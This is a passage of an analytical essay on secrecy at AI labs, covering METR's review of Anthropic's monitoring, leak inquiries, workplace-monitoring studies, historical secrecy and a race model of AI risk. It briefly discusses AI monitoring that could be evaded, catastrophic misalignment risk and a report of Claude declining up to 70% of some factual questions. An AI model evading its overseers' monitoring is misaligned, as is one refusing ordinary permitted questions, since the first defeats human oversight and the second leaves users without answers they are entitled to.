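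The result was different in October 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

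That is one evaluator's judgement, and no other outsider can check the examples. It still deserves a lot of weight, because METR had seen both versions and had little to gain by embarrassing a company that had just given it unusual access. Anthropic may also have had a legitimate reason for leaving the examples out, since a description of what monitoring missed could help someone evade it. The earlier reassurances about redactions therefore don't cover reports that no outsider has compared with the original.

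Under SB 53, a large developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so a regulator can ask for it later. Readers of the published version still have to rely on the developer's description of what was removed.

Someone could also steal a lab's secrets from its outside evaluators. METR reported two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and a later one in which attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. Under the earlier illustrative figures, telling six evaluators a $200 million secret that 50 people already know adds an expected cost of about $4.6 million a year. A lab can avoid most of that cost by leaving out the training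 recipe, which evaluators seldom need to judge how a model behaves or how well the lab monitors it.

### A leak inquiry that leaves room for safety reports

How a lab investigates will influence whether the next worried employee goes to a manager, a regulator or a journalist. A fair inquiry might take these steps.

1. **Stop further loss.** Close the route the information took and preserve the records, without naming a suspect.
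2. **Check for a protected report.** A lawyer who does not answer to the executives criticised in the leak should do this before anyone tries to identify the source. If the information went only to a regulator, the search should normally end there.
3. **Write down what got out and which rule applied on that day.** If the rule was unclear or the lab was still drafting it, the lab should fix the rule and treat the employee's mistake leniently.
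4. **Ask the recipient.** An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can confirm what it received and delete what it shouldn't have. This takes a day or two and may show that very little escaped.
5. **List everyone who had the information.** Access records and monitoring software can narrow the list, but investigators should apply them to everyone on it.
6. **Put the allegation in writing and hear the answer.** The employee may know about a manager's permission or an unanswered request to the IT department.
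7. **Match the penalty to the conduct.** Selling a method to a rival deserves dismissal and a call to the police. One paragraph too many to a hired tester usually deserves a warning, unless the employee has ignored earlier ones.
8. **Deal with the safety concern separately.** Someone outside the inquiry should investigate it by a fixed date, even if the employee did break the rules.

Critics of the company are most at risk in step five. Suppose 200 people had access to a leaked document, ten of them had complained about safety, and one person leaked it. Even if each critic was five times as likely to leak as each of the others, the chance that the leaker was one of the ten is only 21%, and the chance for any particular critic is about 2%. An investigator who starts with the critics will probably question ten innocent people, and everyone else at the lab will notice who they were.

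Labs could avoid much of this trouble by telling staff who work with evaluators the limits beforehand. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A one-page list for each project would be enough. It would name the evaluators, the subjects open and closed to them, and a person who answers doubtful cases in writing within a day. Having this in writing would make it hard for an employee who ignored the list to complain of unclear rules, or for the lab to call a disclosure it had approved a breach of trust.

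## What secrecy does to trust and the flow of information

Most employees never leak anything, but they work under the same access lists, locked rooms and monitoring software as those who do. Hardly anyone has measured how these restrictions affect AI labs. Researchers have instead studied call centres, ordinary offices, the wartime atomic bomb project and old patent records, and some of their findings apply to labs much better than others.

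### Monitoring and morale

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines results from 70 groups of people, some at work and some in laboratory experiments. Each result is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated.

| Outcome | Groups studied | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
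|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half its staff, and half of all staff reported high stress, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that 55.5% of the monitored employees reported high stress, compared with 44.5% of the others.

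Siegel and colleagues found no effect of monitoring on employees' performance. They had expected it to improve performance, which is how employers often justify it. Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources, was slightly more common among monitored staff. Monitoring may not have caused this, since managers tend to watch people more closely where they have already had trouble.

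An experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues suggests that monitoring can cause cheating. They gave about 200 employees a task on which they could cheat, and those who knew about the monitoring cheated more. Tech Newsday's *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (2022) reports that a sense of fairness can soften the effect. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), which surveyed 223 employees in China, found a more favourable result for performance. One survey is weak evidence against results from 32 groups, though monitoring may well help in some workplaces.

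Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and the workplace studies are concentrated in call centres. Job satisfaction suffered most when monitoring came with performance targets (−0.25) or feedback (−0.31). A lab's security software usually provides neither, because it is designed to detect theft rather than slow work, so the average researcher may mind it less than a call-centre agent. But being questioned by an investigator after a false alarm is probably much worse than anything these studies measured.

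Research on monitoring for information security is closer to a lab's situation, but its results are mixed. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* cites some studies in which monitoring made employees follow the rules, and others in which staff who found it intrusive became less willing to follow them. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. A lab could tell staff which records it collects and why, but keep its alert thresholds secret to avoid helping thieves evade them.

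### Withholding knowledge from colleagues

Psychologists use the term "knowledge hiding" for deliberately withholding something a colleague has asked for. Škerlavaj, Černe and Batistič (2023), in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations*, combined 131 studies covering 47,348 people. Hiding correlated with creativity at −0.30, with performance at −0.23 and with distrust at 0.43. Distrust can be a cause of hiding as well as a result, because people tell less to a colleague they don't trust, and that colleague then has a reason to hide things in return.

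*Knowledge hiding and social exchange theory* (Zhang, Takahashi and Rezwan, 2025) covered 66 studies and 20,603 people. It found stronger relationships, at −0.40 for creativity and innovation and −0.47 for performance. It included only studies based on the theory that people return favours and slights, which may have favoured stronger results. Neither review found a clear link between hiding knowledge and wanting to leave the company.

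Whether these figures apply to a lab depends on how its staff refuse to share information. Someone can promise to help and then stall, pretend not to know the answer, or say openly that the information is confidential. *Does Technostress Increase R&D Employees' Knowledge Hiding in the Digital Era?* leaves out open refusals, which involve little deception and which many scholars consider different in nature from the other two. A researcher who says "I'm not cleared to discuss that" is therefore doing something much less harmful than what most of this literature describes. But a lab that tells staff to deny a project exists pushes them towards deceptive refusals, which it can usually avoid by letting them admit that there is a secret.

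A colleague who is honestly refused information still lacks it. *Knowledge hiding and team creativity (2018)* covers 393 knowledge workers in 87 teams in China. Teams with more hiding were less creative, and lower "absorptive capacity", the ability to use outside knowledge that Bostrom also discussed, statistically accounted for the whole difference. If hiding harms creativity in this way, a polite explanation won't fully repair the damage.

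Dividing a company into separate groups can also deprive it of good ideas. For a study published in 2004, the sociologist Ronald Burt asked 673 managers at a large American electronics company how to improve its supply chain. Senior managers gave higher ratings to ideas from people who had contacts in otherwise unconnected groups. Those people may have been more able, and the company was not keeping its groups apart for secrecy. Still, compartments prevent the kind of contact that Burt linked to higher-rated ideas, which fits the complaints about tenting at OpenAI.

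Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) found that keeping an employer's secrets can be isolating and stressful, but also gives people a sense of status and meaning. Gaskell reports in *The Impact On Employees When Asked To Keep Secrets* that their analysis of more than 8,000 responses from US federal employees linked secrecy to more stress and more meaning, but found no direct effect on overall job satisfaction.

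Federal employees work under formal confidentiality rules, so this result probably applies to labs better than the results from call centres do. It may also explain why a lab might restrict too much information, since the managers who decide what to restrict usually get the status themselves, while the people left out get no such compensation.

### The Manhattan Project

Sam Altman called for a "Manhattan Project for AI" in a 2015 email to Elon Musk. The original project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Its director, General Leslie Groves, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and thought it also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

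Scientists disagreed with the rule, and the physicist Leo Szilard complained after the war that it had delayed the bomb. *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, describes the rules as contested from the start. The main exception was Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular talks where scientific staff could hear about the whole problem. Groves accepted the talks reluctantly.

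The physicist Richard Feynman later gave two examples of problems the restrictions caused. In the first, workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing the material without knowing how little of it could start a dangerous chain reaction when dissolved in water. Officials had kept the relevant physics from them. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff were fully informed.

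In the second example, young army recruits ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, about nine times the earlier rate. They had also improved their methods and had more practice by then, so knowing the purpose can't explain the whole increase. Feynman told both stories decades later and may have embellished them.

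The open approach carried a security risk too. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two of the most damaging Soviet spies, worked at Los Alamos, and tighter compartments might have limited what they could pass on. But Fuchs worked on the design of the plutonium bomb, so no workable access list would have kept the design from him.

Labs don't have an army to guard an isolated town, and their staff can leave for a competitor, so the overall pace of the bomb project is weak evidence of how much tenting harms a lab. The Oak Ridge case is much more relevant to labs because it depends only on one group having the safety knowledge while another handles the danger. A lab could repeat the problem by sharing a dangerous test result only with researchers when the engineers who run the model also need it.

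### A research institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the theory of making advanced AI safe. *MIRI's 2018 update (2018)* announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would be kept internal unless someone made a case for releasing them. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, worried that some results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they were safe to publish, and to spend less time writing up their work for outsiders.

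The policy did not obviously stop people from joining. *MIRI's 2018 in review (2019)* lists three new research staff since MIRI's 2017 fundraiser and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, described its secrecy much less favourably. In a 2021 LessWrong post, she wrote that before the public announcement, management had told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Others connected with MIRI disputed parts of her post. If she was right about the rule, the institute had lost some of the free internal discussion that Soares wanted secrecy to protect.

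In December 2020 MIRI announced that its new line of research had "largely failed". Because the work was secret, outsiders who might have found a mistake earlier never saw it, and other researchers could learn little from the failure. Secrecy may not have been the reason it failed, since the problems were very hard.

This danger is smaller in a commercial lab's capabilities work, because a training run soon shows whether a secret method works. Much of its safety research has no such quick test. A plan to control systems that don't exist yet can seem sound to everyone inside the organisation for years, as MIRI's research programme may have. Labs therefore risk the most from secrecy in safety research, which is also where Bostrom considers openness most beneficial.

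### Secret patents in the Second World War

From 1940 to 1945 the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25 filed. They covered technologies such as radar, synthetic materials and codes. An inventor under such an order could not get a patent, and could go to prison for disclosing the invention. Most of the orders stayed in force until 30 November 1945, when the government lifted nearly all of them. Fewer than 800 were left at the end of the year, mainly on nuclear energy.

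Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to measure how secrecy affected later research. He compared inventions filed early in the war, which often stayed secret for years, with those filed in 1945, which stayed secret for months, and measured both against open patents of the same type and year. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy.

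Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer, to be cited later. A citation here indicates that someone patented a closely related invention, so longer secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work. The difference appeared in inventions filed three to four years afterwards and then faded, so other inventors were delayed but did not miss the ideas permanently.

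Gross found no such effect for government contractors, or for all companies taken together. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with reliable people who needed it, and they had the government as a customer. Either might have protected them, and the study can't separate the two explanations. If sharing did, a lab could avoid much of the harm from secrecy by sharing its secrets with chosen outsiders.

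Companies with a high share of secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts were most affected. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946.

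Gross tracked how often 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents appeared in later patents and scanned books. Until 1945, stems from secret patents appeared no more often than the others. Their use then jumped, which suggests that the secrecy orders had kept the ideas out of print.

Spies can still steal an idea that is kept out of print. In December 1944 Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer spying for the Soviet Union, handed his contact a complete proximity fuze, a secret device that explodes a shell near its target. Gross's test could not have detected this leak. Gross also left out Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

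Secrecy should delay other AI researchers too, though probably for less time than the wartime orders delayed other inventors. The orders added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940 or 1941, five times the length of DeepMind's embargo on papers. AI researchers seldom wait two and a half years before someone else finds the same method, and people who change jobs also spread methods, as the research on noncompetes suggests. The harm to the secret's owner is less likely to carry over to AI, because a lab can sell a model built with its secret method, while a company under a wartime order usually couldn't sell the invention.

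### When knowing about rivals raises the danger

Delaying competitors may be good for the world if they would otherwise race each other and neglect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of such a race and concluded that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

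A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, so when it is large, skill usually decides the race. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others will do.

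Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. It also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay there and the risk of disaster is zero.
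- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best choice works out as *s* = *c*/2. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, which is 0.4. If it chose more, the weaker team could cut its own safety far enough to win, and would do so because it has nothing to lose. The risk is 60%.

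Full information is sometimes safer. If the teams' capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, the stronger team would see that it was far ahead and choose full safety, but it would accept a 5% risk if it knew only its own capability. The table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, using the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
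|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Total ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, or tied for safest, but it is no longer possible. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Labs now test their models constantly, so they can choose only between the last two columns, where the difference in safety is smaller and sometimes favours openness. With five teams the difference nearly disappears, and the number of competitors matters far more than what they know.

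The model also keeps enmity fixed, although secrecy can increase it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In the first row of the table, secrecy gives a 33% risk. Full information would give a lower risk if it also reduced enmity from 1 to below about 0.76. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between real labs, so the calculation shows only that a moderate gain in trust could outweigh the effect the paper warns about.

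Another objection is that the teams in the model are never wrong about the odds. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. A lab that overestimates a secretive rival may cut corners to catch up when it is already ahead. Musk's fear of DeepMind in 2016 shows how anxious a competitor can become with limited information.

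A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objects that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. This is a good point about ordinary reliability, since customers won't pay for an AI that deletes their files, but it is weaker for rare disasters, which a product can avoid for years by luck. The arms race model also has a single finish line, whereas today's labs release one AI model after another and several can make money at once. That should reduce the pressure to win any particular round, unless one lab comes to expect a lead that nobody can close.

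The result gives labs a reason to be careful about announcing how close they are to a major advance, especially when a single bitter rival is just behind them. The model covers only information about capability, so the result is not a reason to withhold safety methods or warnings.

### What rival labs tell each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

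The exercise gave each company information that its own tests might have missed. It revealed little about who was ahead, because both companies had already released the models and advertised what they could do, and neither had to explain its training methods. Under the race model, this is about the safest information that rivals can exchange. The exercise did not test whether two labs would show each other a dangerous unreleased model.

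Anthropic and OpenAI remained rivals while they cooperated on safety. A few weeks before the results of their joint safety work came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. Separating the two kinds of access let the companies continue their joint work despite the commercial dispute.

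The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, provides a more permanent channel. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. A lab that discovers a new way round a model's safeguards can then warn others whose models may have the same weakness.

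Such warnings help the recipient, but the sender has to admit to a flaw and may reveal how its system works. Labs therefore have an incentive to receive more warnings than they send. The public can't tell how much this happens, because the Forum doesn't publish the warnings or say how many each member sends. Information can also flow through outside evaluators with access to several labs, a group the race model leaves out. They can compare unreleased models without telling any lab how far its rivals have got.

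**Competition law.** American and European law restrict agreements between competitors, and an exchange of sensitive commercial information can be evidence of an illegal agreement, so labs have to be careful about discussing prices, release dates or planned spending. Security information is easier to share. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because it is usually technical and contains little about prices or plans. A warning about how attackers got past a model's safeguards fits that description well.

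Labs can also do research jointly. Under a US law, companies that notify the government of a research venture can limit their antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount. The venture must still pass the ordinary test of whether it does more good than harm to competition.

Technical cooperation between rivals can break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The Commission did not object to all of the carmakers' technical talks. AI labs that agreed to do no more than a minimum of safety testing would run a similar risk.

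An agreement to do more testing is easier to defend, particularly if each lab remains free to do more than it requires. The difficult case is a promise by several labs to delay their next models until they have solved a safety problem. That might be the most useful agreement they could make, but it would keep better products from customers, and American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. The delay would be much easier to defend if a government ordered it.
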